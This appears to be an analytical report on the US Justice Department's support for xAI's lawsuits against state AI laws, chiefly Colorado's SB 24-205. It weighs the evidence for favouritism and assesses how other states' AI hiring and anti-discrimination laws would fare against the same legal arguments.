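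Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, announced the intervention by writing "We join @xai's landmark suit". Government lawyers do not usually promote a private litigant's case so warmly. But Dhillon also called the intervention the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, which would have been a reason to celebrate no matter who the plaintiff was.

The strongest evidence for the administration is that Trump singled out Colorado's law in Order 14365 four months before xAI sued, though Musk or his allies may have influenced the order. Axios asked the Justice Department whether it had intervened as part of the work Trump had ordered against state AI laws, but had received no reply by publication.

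The department also asked for more than it would have needed just to help Musk. Blocking the whole statute would have helped xAI's competitors too, and every Colorado employer that uses screening software.

The intervention probably did little for xAI in the short term, since a pause and a new law were already expected. But it gave xAI a public endorsement of its case and an ally that can appeal independently.

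### Comparing the disputes

A better test of favouritism is to compare what the department did in similar disputes, with and without Musk.

| Dispute | Who sued | Federal step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | xAI | Intervened on xAI's side, April 2026 | The parties agreed to pause enforcement, and legislators replaced the law |
| California's law on disclosing AI training data | xAI | No intervention by 24 April 2026 | A court refused to block the law in March 2026 |
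| Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools | xAI | Statement of interest, 18 August 2026 | A court refused an injunction on 4 September, and xAI appealed |
| Turbines in Southaven, Mississippi | The NAACP, against xAI | Moved to intervene and dismiss, 15 June 2026 | The judge allowed intervention but refused dismissal |
| Illinois's diversity disclosure law | A group opposed to racial preferences | Intervened against the state, early 2025 | A court dismissed the federal complaint in August 2025, and the department appealed |

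### The turbines in Mississippi

The Mississippi case is the critics' best evidence. xAI runs its turbines in Southaven, just south of Memphis, without an air permit. By mid-May 2026 it had installed at least 57, each the size of a house, according to Talking Points Memo. Together they could emit more than 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Nearly 160,000 people live within six miles, and 77% of them are people of colour. xAI's parent company says it complies fully with the law, and Mississippi decided that no permit was necessary.

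The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters and lets the federal government intervene in such suits at any time. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's suit "as a plaintiff", formally on the same side as the NAACP. It then relied on a rule that lets a plaintiff withdraw a lawsuit at an early stage. If the court had agreed, the department would have joined the case in order to end it permanently.

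The department argued that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, so citizens cannot pursue a case the government wants to drop. It cited *United States ex rel. Polansky* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let the government end a whistleblower's fraud suit after joining it. But Congress wrote that power into the fraud statute, whereas the Clean Air Act gives the government only a right to intervene. Ann Carlson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Daly and Condon that the argument was "particularly audacious".

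Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case in October but refused to dismiss it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) welcomed the ruling and called citizen suits "an essential backstop" when regulators fail to act. On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that citizen suits do not infringe on the president's constitutional powers. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

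Dismissing the NAACP's suit would have directly relieved only xAI, whereas blocking SB 24-205 would have relieved thousands of businesses. The Justice Department wrote that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because the data centre supports military operations. xAI has told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. If so, the government was partly protecting its own supplier, which is a more respectable motive than friendship but still benefits Musk.

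The department's actions can also be explained without Musk. Its theory, had it succeeded, would have let the government stop citizen suits against any polluter, and the administration has been trying to loosen environmental rules since 2025. Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, said that responsibility for enforcement belongs to the executive branch, "not private interest groups". If the department has not tried to dismiss similar suits against companies with no connection to Musk, choosing xAI as the first company to benefit would look much worse.

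The department's positions in Colorado and Mississippi are legally compatible, even though it welcomed a private lawsuit in one state and tried to end a private lawsuit in the other. xAI was asserting its own constitutional rights against a state, whereas the NAACP was enforcing a federal statute and seeking penalties that would go to the US Treasury. But the NAACP also wanted to stop pollution that its members breathe, so its suit was more than a substitute for government enforcement.

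### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

"Nudification" tools use AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban them, effective 1 August. Most laws on such images punish the people who create them, but Minnesota's applies to whoever owns or controls the website, app or software. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a company can be liable even if it did not know what a user had made. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation.

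xAI sued on 27 July. It accepted that Minnesota may ban the distribution of fake nudes made without consent, but argued that the law also covers images to which the person agreed, as well as body parts that people routinely show in public. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) adds that Grok's "spicy mode" had provoked a backlash from governments around the world. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied that there are plenty of worthy debates about AI policy and that "This is not one of them."

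The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the hearing. It argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should grant the injunction. This was considerably less help than it gave in Colorado. If the department had been determined to win for Musk, it could at least have asked for the injunction.

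Still, the filing weakens part of the administration's explanation. Minnesota's ban on fake nudes has nothing to do with DEI or disparate impact, so the wider policy against state AI rules can explain the filing, but the reasons Dhillon and Sacks gave in April cannot. The department could easily have stayed out, but it chose to give up some of its credibility to support a company challenging the ban.

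The government's help made no visible difference. On 4 September the court refused the injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge found no irreparable harm, thought the balance of harms tipped "steeply" in the state's favour, and did not discuss whether xAI's constitutional argument was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

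### California's disclosure law

xAI's case against California's law on training data is evidence against automatic favouritism. When a federal court refused to block that law in March 2026, xAI was fighting without the Justice Department as a party. The department had not intervened by 24 April either, since Axios described its move in Colorado that day as its first intervention against a state AI regulation.

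The difference has a legal explanation. xAI's main objection in California was that the law compelled speech, which gave the department no automatic right to intervene. The department could still have asked a judge for permission to join or filed a statement of interest, as it later did in Minnesota. Its absence suggests that an xAI lawsuit alone was not enough to bring the department in, at least that spring.

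### The Illinois case, without Musk

The closest comparison to the Colorado case is a challenge to an Illinois law. Since January 2025, the law has required non-profit corporations that report grants of $1 million or more to other charities to publish aggregate data on the race, gender, disability status and other characteristics of their directors and officers, though individuals may decline to answer. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued to block the law. Musk had no part in the suit, which the Justice Department joined under the same section of the Civil Rights Act that it later used in the Colorado case.

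The department's argument was also nearly the same. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of United States’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) said that a state may not "induce, encourage or promote" discrimination by private organisations that the state itself could not practise. The department argued that charities would choose directors by race to avoid public shaming, much as it later argued that companies in Colorado would adjust their software by race to avoid liability. The argument about charities had some support in the legislative record, because the bill's main sponsor in the Illinois Senate had said the goal was to "nudge" them to diversify their boards.

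Dhillon's division filed that memorandum on 8 April 2025, a year and a day before xAI sued Colorado and fifteen days before Trump signed his order against disparate impact. This is good evidence that the department would have wanted to challenge SB 24-205 even if Musk had never founded an AI company.

On 20 August 2025 the district court in Chicago dismissed the federal complaint because the government had not shown standing. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Intervening Plaintiff-Appellant* responds that a violation of federal law always injures the United States as a sovereign, and that the government may also sue to protect its citizens' rights.

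The same problem could arise in Denver. Under *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017), an intervenor needs its own standing to seek relief beyond what the original plaintiff requested. Colorado could therefore argue that the department has no standing to seek protection for companies other than xAI. The Chicago ruling does not bind the judge in Denver, who may well disagree with it.

### The department's other disputes with Colorado

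Colorado would be a likely target even without xAI. The Justice Department sued the state and the city of Denver in May 2025 over laws that limit cooperation with immigration officers. In 2026 it also challenged Colorado's 2013 ban on large-capacity ammunition magazines. According to Law360's *DOJ Says Enforcing Colo. Magazine Ban Violates Civil Rights*, Colorado replied that the federal statute behind that challenge was too narrow to support it, and the department answered that Congress had deliberately made the statute broad. *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Dhillon had also sued California over a gun law.

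A dispute about U visas is a more useful comparison, because the department again tried to join someone else's lawsuit. These visas let some crime victims from abroad stay in the country temporarily if an official certifies that they are helping an investigation. Colorado requires officials to certify a victim as helpful unless records show that the victim refused or failed to help when reasonably asked. Local officials sued in January 2026. The Justice Department's *Motion to Intervene* (2026), filed on 2 June, argued that federal immigration law preempts Colorado's rules.

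The department took more than four months to act in that case, explaining that it had only recently learned of the lawsuit and had to consult other agencies. It joined xAI's case after fifteen days. A critic could fairly ask why Musk's company got such a quick response. The administration can reasonably point out that Trump had already identified SB 24-205 as a problem, xAI's lawsuit was national news, and the law was due to take effect on 30 June.

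The hostility is mutual. By 8 September 2026, Weiser had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration, about four a month. His office counted 45 as successful to date, 8 as unsuccessful and 27 as pending, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* (2026). Being sued this often gives the administration reasons to join a case against Colorado, whoever brought it.

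### What the comparison can show about motive

The department very probably had reasons other than helping Musk for joining the Colorado case. It had used the same equal protection theory in Illinois, and it regularly goes to court against states led by Democrats. It pursued both policies without Musk. Given these policies and Order 14365, the Colorado intervention was unsurprising.

In Mississippi, by contrast, Republican Governor Tate Reeves supported xAI, and the federal government sided with the state's regulators. Neither the equal protection theory nor the dispute with Democratic states is relevant there. Support for building AI infrastructure and a wish to help Musk would each explain the motion.

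xAI sues states unusually often, so three cases with federal filings on its side do not by themselves show favouritism. If xAI brought three of every four challenges to state AI laws and the Justice Department chose which ones to support at random, three quarters of its support would still go to xAI on average. Showing favouritism would require comparing the share of xAI's cases that the department supports with the share it supports of similar cases brought by other companies.

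The disputes above do not allow that comparison. xAI brought all three challenges to state AI laws, so they do not show how the department would treat OpenAI or a small start-up with the same complaint. The closest comparison is a free-speech case over California's law on election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, brought the original suit in 2024, and a court blocked the law. If Axios is right that Colorado was the department's first such intervention, it had not intervened in Kohls's case by April 2026 either. But the case is weak evidence, because Kohls sued before Trump returned to office and more than a year before Order 14365, and Musk's social network X joined the litigation over a companion law.

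The accusation of favouritism would be much weaker if the department sued over a state AI law on its own initiative or joined a case brought by one of Musk's rivals. It would be somewhat stronger if the department turned down a rival with an equally good case. Records of contacts between Musk's companies and the department would be better evidence, but court dockets do not contain them. An official might also help Musk without being asked, by guessing what the president wants.

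The government can also favour a person without intending to. Musk's company benefited from the department's filings in three states, and he was the president's largest donor. Even if every filing had a sound legal basis, people have reason to doubt the department's impartiality. The department could have reduced those doubts by explaining how it chooses cases.

### Who lost protection

SB 24-205 would have protected people in Colorado who apply for things such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and university places. When the department intervened, employers did not yet owe applicants any notice, and no rejected borrower had used the right to appeal. The Miami Herald called the rules "dormant" and reported that both the technology industry and groups that want to regulate AI had criticised them.

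So the department tried to stop a protection from taking effect, rather than take away one that people were already using. If it had been concerned only about discrimination, it could have asked for a narrower order that left the notices, reasons and appeals in place.

The clearest loss for consumers is the pause on enforcement, which may leave companies unpunished for violations in the first months of the replacement law. The Justice Department joined the request for the pause and Colorado agreed to it, so they share responsibility.

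The department would dispute that it sided against consumers. In its view, a job applicant rejected because an employer adjusted its software by race is also a consumer, and SB 24-205 would have made such rejections more likely. The argument has some merit, but it does not apply to the law's procedural rights, such as the right to correct an error in one's file, which applicants would have had regardless of race.

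The people affected in the other xAI cases had more immediate interests. Minnesota's law protects people whose photographs someone might turn into fake nudes, and it remained in force after the September ruling. In Mississippi, the turbines were already running when the department tried to end the lawsuit. Reeves argues that the company's own power plant spares local residents higher electricity bills, so some consumers might gain from it while the neighbours breathe the exhaust. Brown's rulings allowed the neighbours' case to continue. If the department had succeeded, the neighbours would have lost a legal remedy they were using, so the charge about lost protection is much more serious in Mississippi than in Colorado.

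### Whether the Civil Rights Division reversed its purpose

Under President Joe Biden, the Civil Rights Division worked to prevent discrimination by AI. Its head, Kristen Clarke, brought together the civil rights offices of several federal agencies to coordinate enforcement and policy on AI, the Justice Department announced at the time. The division held its fourth such meeting shortly before the first anniversary of Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The Justice Department has since archived its account of that meeting.

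Under Dhillon the division has gone to court against a state law meant to prevent such discrimination. This plainly reverses its policy on disparate impact. Whether it also reverses the division's purpose depends on what one thinks civil rights law is for. Clarke's division regarded unequal results as a harm the law should address even when nobody intended it, while Dhillon regards pressure to equalise results as discrimination. Each can cite a statute or a constitutional clause, and the Supreme Court has not fully settled the conflict between them.

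The change began before the Colorado case. The division had already made the main argument in Illinois, and the department had removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules four months before it joined xAI's challenge. Although the NAACP was the plaintiff in the Mississippi case, the motion there is poor evidence about the division because it came from the department's environmental lawyers and Woodward's office.

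Since April 2025, federal agencies have given disparate-impact cases low priority, so a Colorado job applicant whom a hiring tool unintentionally disadvantages can expect little federal help and has to find a lawyer or rely on the state. The Justice Department therefore challenged Colorado's law after reduced federal enforcement had made state protection more valuable.

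## What the case means for other states' AI anti-discrimination laws

Several other states, and New York City, also have rules on discrimination by hiring software and similar tools. None of them copied SB 24-205, so their exposure to the federal campaign depends on how many of its disputed features they share. xAI and the Justice Department objected to five:

- liability for effects that nobody intended (the department's count one)
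- the diversity exception (count two)
- duties on developers of general-purpose models such as Grok
- compelled disclosures, including reports to the attorney general, who under the Colorado General Assembly's text could also demand a developer's documentation within 90 days
- reach beyond the state's borders

| Law | Liability for unintended effects | Diversity exception for AI | Duties on developers | Disclosures | Reach |
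|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 (repealed) | Yes, if "unlawful" | Yes | Duty of care, documentation | To customers, the public and the attorney general | Colorado residents anywhere |
| Illinois's Human Rights Act amendment (January 2026) | Yes | No | None | Notice to workers | Employers with staff in Illinois |
| California's employment rules (October 2025) | Yes | No | Vendors can be liable as an employer's agents | None, but employers must keep records | Jobs connected to California |
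| California's privacy rules on automated decisions (January 2027) | None of their own | No | Few | Notice to consumers, risk information to the state | California residents, except for conduct wholly outside the state |
| New Jersey's disparate-impact rules (December 2025) | Yes | No | None specific to AI | None | Same as the state's discrimination law |
| New York City's hiring-tool law (enforcement began July 2023) | No | No | None | Published results of a yearly bias audit, notice to candidates | Jobs in the city |
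| Connecticut's 2026 act (notices from October 2027) | Only under older law | No | Information for employers, if the tool is sold for employment decisions | Notice to workers and applicants | Workers and applicants in Connecticut |
| Texas's 2025 law (January 2026) | No | No | No building AI with intent to discriminate | To the attorney general on demand | Includes products that Texans use |

Count two would not apply to the other laws, because none has an exception like Colorado's. Count one is a more serious threat to them.

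### Exposure to the equal protection argument

Count one applies most closely to New Jersey's rules. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) prohibit a practice with a disparate impact unless it is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. The division first proposed that the alternative must be "equally effective", but deleted those words after the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the state bar association objected. An employer may therefore have to accept an alternative that costs somewhat more or is somewhat less efficient, such as assessing applicants individually.

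Suppose an employer uses a screening tool to select 100 accountants. Of those selected, 80 are capable, and one group's selection rate is 0.67 times the other's. Structured interviews would find 79 capable people and raise that ratio to 0.90, but would take an extra week. Under an "equally effective" test, the employer could probably keep the tool. In New Jersey it might have to switch, and the division does not quantify in its explanation how much worse an alternative may be. A cautious employer has a reason to narrow the gap before anyone complains, and the Justice Department describes that pressure as compulsion.

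New Jersey is nonetheless in a stronger legal position than Colorado was. The state's supreme court recognised disparate-impact claims under its discrimination law in 2005, and the rules include an explicit defence for employers. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) describes them as largely a codification of the courts' three-step test. The state's announcement, quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025), says they "do not create additional liability". A judge would more or less have to reject disparate-impact law as such to strike the rules down on the department's theory, which a district judge is unlikely to do. The rules would be in much greater danger if the Supreme Court took up Scalia's question from *Ricci*.

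Illinois's law is closer to Colorado's in its wording. *Public Act 103-0804* makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on a protected ground. The clause is specific to AI and contains no business-necessity defence. But legislators put it in the state's Human Rights Act, so a court could interpret "discrimination" using the tests that already apply under that act. They also did not require employers to check for bias every year, as Colorado did, so the department has less basis for arguing that the law pressures employers.

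The same act bans employers from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". The department would find it awkward to attack that ban, because an employer that filters out Black neighbourhoods to avoid Black applicants is discriminating by race. An employer that uses zip codes to estimate commuting times is a harder case, which the act does not mention.

California's employment rules, written by the state's Civil Rights Council, apply existing discrimination law, including disparate-impact law, to automated tools. Their legal exposure is similar to New Jersey's. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, so the Justice Department could argue that they push employers to look at applicants' race.

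New York City's hiring-tool law does not make employers liable for unequal results. An employer may use an automated tool only if an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. In the example of 60 selections from group A and 40 from group B, the employer would publish a ratio of 0.67 and could keep using the tool. But publication still puts pressure on employers. In the Illinois case about charity boards, the department argued that organisations would choose people by race to avoid public shaming, and it could reuse that argument here almost unchanged. The city's best reply is probably that its law makes public how a tool performs, not who works for the company. The audit also leaves out a good deal, including age, so it would not have revealed bias against the 58-year-old accountant.

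Count one threatens Connecticut's and Texas's laws the least. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires notices regardless of how different groups fare. Another section prevents employers from using the software as a defence to a discrimination complaint, and lets the state's civil rights commission or a court consider an employer's bias testing, including the results and how the employer responded to them. That gives employers some reason to close any gap they find between groups, but much less than Colorado's duty of care did.

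Under Texas's AI act, a person may not develop or deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent, as quoted in DCI Consulting's *Texas Passes AI Governance Law*. Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* overstates the act's effect by describing it as eliminating disparate impact as a theory of discrimination in AI cases. Statistics can still count as evidence of intent, and Texas's ordinary employment law recognises disparate-impact claims on six grounds, including race and sex, according to Counsel Stack's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* (2026). If count one is right as the department wrote it, part of Texas's Labor Code is also open to legal challenge.

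### Exposure to xAI's other claims

The Illinois and New York City laws regulate employers, so xAI would struggle to show that either applies to it as Grok's developer. That also affects the federal campaign, because the department was able to join the Colorado case only after a private company had sued. An employer could sue instead, but it would have to publicly attack a law that protects its own applicants. Jenner & Block expected the department's support for xAI to encourage other private plaintiffs. Laws that put duties on AI companies are more likely to attract a plaintiff that can afford a long case.

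Connecticut requires developers to give employers the information they need to write their notices, but only if someone advertised, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence employment decisions. xAI could avoid this duty by not offering Grok for that purpose, so it would have trouble arguing that Connecticut regulates the design of a general chatbot. In Texas, developers are liable only for intentional discrimination, and the AI chapter may not be read to impose a requirement that adversely affects free speech (Texas Legislature, 2025). xAI challenged Colorado's law even though it had a similar clause.

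California's privacy rules are the most open to a challenge over compelled disclosure. Zweifel-Keegan lists what a company must tell people before it uses an automated tool, including what type of output the tool produces, what part humans play, and how the company will decide if someone opts out. Because these are facts about a product, a court could well apply the lenient test for factual disclosures. The risk assessments that California also requires are more vulnerable because they call for judgements. The appeals court that covers California has already ruled for X in a dispute over compelled reports.

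xAI's argument about state borders has less to work with. California's privacy law covers residents who are travelling, but exempts conduct that takes place wholly outside the state. That exemption would dispose of many cases like xAI's example of the out-of-state clinic. Texas's law may actually reach further, because it applies to companies whose products Texans use, wherever the companies are. But it asks so little of private businesses that they would struggle to prove a heavy burden on interstate commerce.

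The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy mainly concerns laws that might lead companies to alter a model's outputs, so it threatens liability rules more than notice requirements. The agency did not respond when Stateline asked which state and city laws officials thought violated federal law (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

A ruling in Denver would not settle these questions for other states. Even a decision from the appeals court above it would bind federal courts only in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming, and none of the laws listed after Colorado's in the table comes from those states. For Illinois, the department's appeal in the charity-board case matters more, because it is before the court whose decisions bind federal judges there. xAI's appeal over the training-data law is more relevant to California. The pause on enforcement in Colorado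 is also a weak precedent. Cole stresses in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Weiser agreed to it without a court order, and another attorney general could refuse.

### What states have done since April 2026

States were passing more AI laws each year before xAI sued. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) counts 635 AI bills in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 145 did, though the share that passed fell from about 16% to 12%. In June 2026, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more bills than in 2025, including bills by Republicans. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), which reported her comments, also reported that legislators had retreated from broad measures, including attempts to hold developers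 responsible for bias, and were writing narrower laws on chatbots, children and notice to workers.

Connecticut is the clearest example of both trends. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed its act on 27 May, 33 days after the Justice Department joined xAI's case. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) notes that the act is not as broad as Colorado's new law. A stronger bill in the same session would have required regular independent bias audits and let employees sue. The last step listed in LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026) is a favourable committee report on 17 April, a week before the intervention. The bill may have stalled for reasons other than the intervention, and the legislature still passed a law on AI in employment.

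On 15 May the Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules on the notice that employers must give when they use AI in employment decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reported that the notice would have covered how an employer uses AI and what kinds of data go into its decisions. By 8 June the department had withdrawn the proposal and cancelled the hearing. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) points out that employers still have to comply with the state's statute, although it is unclear what notice is sufficient. One open question is who must receive it, since the statute covers recruitment but mentions notice only to an "employee".

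The timing is weak evidence that the Colorado case influenced Illinois's decision, because state officials published the proposal three weeks after the Justice Department intervened. They probably would not have done so if the intervention had deterred them. The reason they gave, as quoted by Ogletree Deakins (2026), was "continued collaboration with other state agencies". That collaboration could have included legal advice about Colorado, but the quotation does not show that it did.

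New Jersey kept its rules, and its civil rights division had published further guidance in March. In June, California legislators were advancing the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, which would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, six months before xAI sued Colorado.

Politicians of both parties defended the states' right to act. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator who sponsored an Illinois bill on catastrophic risks that passed almost unanimously, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had argued before the intervention that states should keep the power to regulate AI. Florida's Republicans were divided, Levy reports. Daniel Perez, the speaker of the state House, deferred to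 Trump's view that the federal government should set AI rules, and Governor Ron DeSantis replied that it was not doing so. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress not to preempt state laws. About twenty attorneys general, including Weiser, later opposed the FTC's proposal.

None of the state politicians Levy quotes mentions the Colorado lawsuit. In mid-June, seven weeks after the Justice Department intervened in the case in Denver, Levy wrote that the White House had given no sign that it would go to court against a state AI law. Legislators may have discussed the case in private, but it does not seem to have been prominent in their public arguments.

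### Whether the lawsuit caused the retreat

States had begun to retreat from broad anti-discrimination bills almost thirteen months before xAI sued. The first version of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* defined algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same words as Colorado's law, as an "unlawful differential treatment or impact". On 14 March 2025 its sponsor, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione, introduced a replacement that required proof of intent, as Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two-Step* describes. On 24 March Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill that resembled Colorado's law.

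Cost and the fear of losing business explain much of this. Levy reports that governors stopped earlier bills because they considered them too onerous for the industry's development. Among Democrats, Polis had the same concern about Colorado's law, and Lamont had opposed broader AI bills in Connecticut. LexBlog writes that the legislature passed the 2026 act after "a long back-and-forth."

These worries are harder to separate from lobbying, since companies have an incentive to tell governors that a bill will eliminate jobs. The Next Web reports that Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It backs candidates who prefer uniform federal rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. These sums show that the industry cares about state laws, but not that the money changed a vote on a discrimination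 bill.

Direct pressure from the White House has a much clearer effect. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. A House committee had approved the bill unanimously. Officials spoke to Fiefia several times but offered no changes that would satisfy them, and the bill died in the Senate. The bill did not concern discrimination, and the letter came two months before xAI's lawsuit. The White House's opposition is still the best example of a federal step that stopped a state AI bill, and it took far less effort than a lawsuit.

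The threat to withhold federal money probably had less effect. Jenner & Block wrote that the Commerce Department had yet to release its list of burdensome state laws, which was due in March. If so, no state could tell whether it stood to lose money. The Next Web had reported ten days earlier that the department published the list on time, naming laws in Colorado, California and New York, but the law firm seems likely to be right.

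The lawsuit may therefore play a modest role. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Denver, told Stateline that he expected the legal battle and the FTC's proposal to push states towards "more niche" subjects on which Republicans and Democrats agree, such as deepfakes and children's safety. This is an outside lawyer's forecast, and states were already moving that way.

The bills of 2026 cannot settle the question. Many legislatures had finished for the year, or passed their deadlines for new bills, when the department intervened on 24 April. Broad laws are also rare in any year. Suppose ten states each consider a Colorado-style bill and each bill has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that none passes is

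0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so a year without a new law would be unremarkable even if the lawsuit deterred nobody. The sessions that start in January 2027 will be a better test, particularly if states keep passing chatbot laws but stop introducing bills on discrimination.

### Drafting choices and what they give up

A state can remove most of what xAI and the Justice Department attacked. Some of the changes cost very little.

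Dropping a diversity exception is the easiest change. An employer that uses AI only to widen its search for applicants would lose explicit protection but would rarely need it. Legislators should be careful not to also delete protection for companies that test their own systems, which Colorado put in the same clause. Without some such protection, a company may prefer not to look for bias. Connecticut instead treats good testing as evidence, which is a reasonable substitute but offers less certainty than an exemption.

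Excluding decisions that take place wholly outside the state would also reduce the law's coverage only slightly. The law would not cover a Coloradan who visits a clinic in another state, but it would still cover nearly everyone who applies for a job, a flat or a loan in Colorado.

A bigger choice is whether to rely on existing civil rights law, as Colorado does in SB 26-189. Decades of court decisions then supply the definitions and the business-necessity defence, which answers much of the vagueness complaint. A challenger also has to attack the older law. But nobody has to check a tool before using it, and a rejected applicant has to discover the discrimination and then prove it. New Jersey partly makes up for this by holding employers responsible for the tools they buy, whoever developed them (Boudjalis, 2026, *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*). That gives employers a reason to question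 their suppliers, but it doesn't help applicants find out what happened. If the Supreme Court ended disparate-impact liability, a law that borrowed it would immediately lose most of its force.

A state that wants to keep a preventive duty of care could write the business-necessity defence into it. SB 24-205 had no such clause, which made the worry about racial balancing more credible. The drawback is that some applicants would lose out because of sound tools that produce unequal results, as they already can under federal law. The Justice Department would probably still object to any duty to review results by race, so adding the defence would reduce the legal risk but not remove it.

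Replacing a duty of care with notice and human review removes the main target of count one, because a company's obligations no longer depend on how groups fare. But it also makes the group pattern very hard to see. If the tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, the employer sends 40 rejections to group A and 60 to group B. Every notice can be accurate, but no recipient can tell from it that group B's selection rate was a third lower. A human reviewer who looks at one file at a time has the same difficulty, and may follow the tool's advice.

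California's privacy rules define the tools they cover as those that substantially replace human judgement. A company can therefore avoid the rules by having a trained person review the output and other relevant information, with authority to decide differently. For many applicants, this review may be better than an appeal afterwards. But the company then does not have to notify them under those rules, even if its reviewers nearly always agree with the software.

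Published audits like New York City's would expose the gap, but they would also invite the Justice Department's argument about public shaming. Connecticut's failed bill would have gone further by combining audits with private lawsuits. A state that did both would learn the most about biased tools but would probably also have to spend the most defending its law.

Limiting developers' duties to tools sold for employment decisions, as Connecticut does, protects a state from much of xAI's free-speech case, but it excludes general chatbots. If a recruiter pastes résumés into one, the employer must still tell applicants how the tool will assess their data. The employer may not know how it does this, and the developer does not have to help.

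Texas's intent standard is the safest from legal challenge but gives the least protection against discrimination. If a hiring tool learns from past decisions to mark down women, the developer and the employer haven't broken the AI law unless they intended that result. Only the attorney general can enforce that law. A woman whom the tool rejected could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the older Labor Code, which protects her better than the AI law does.
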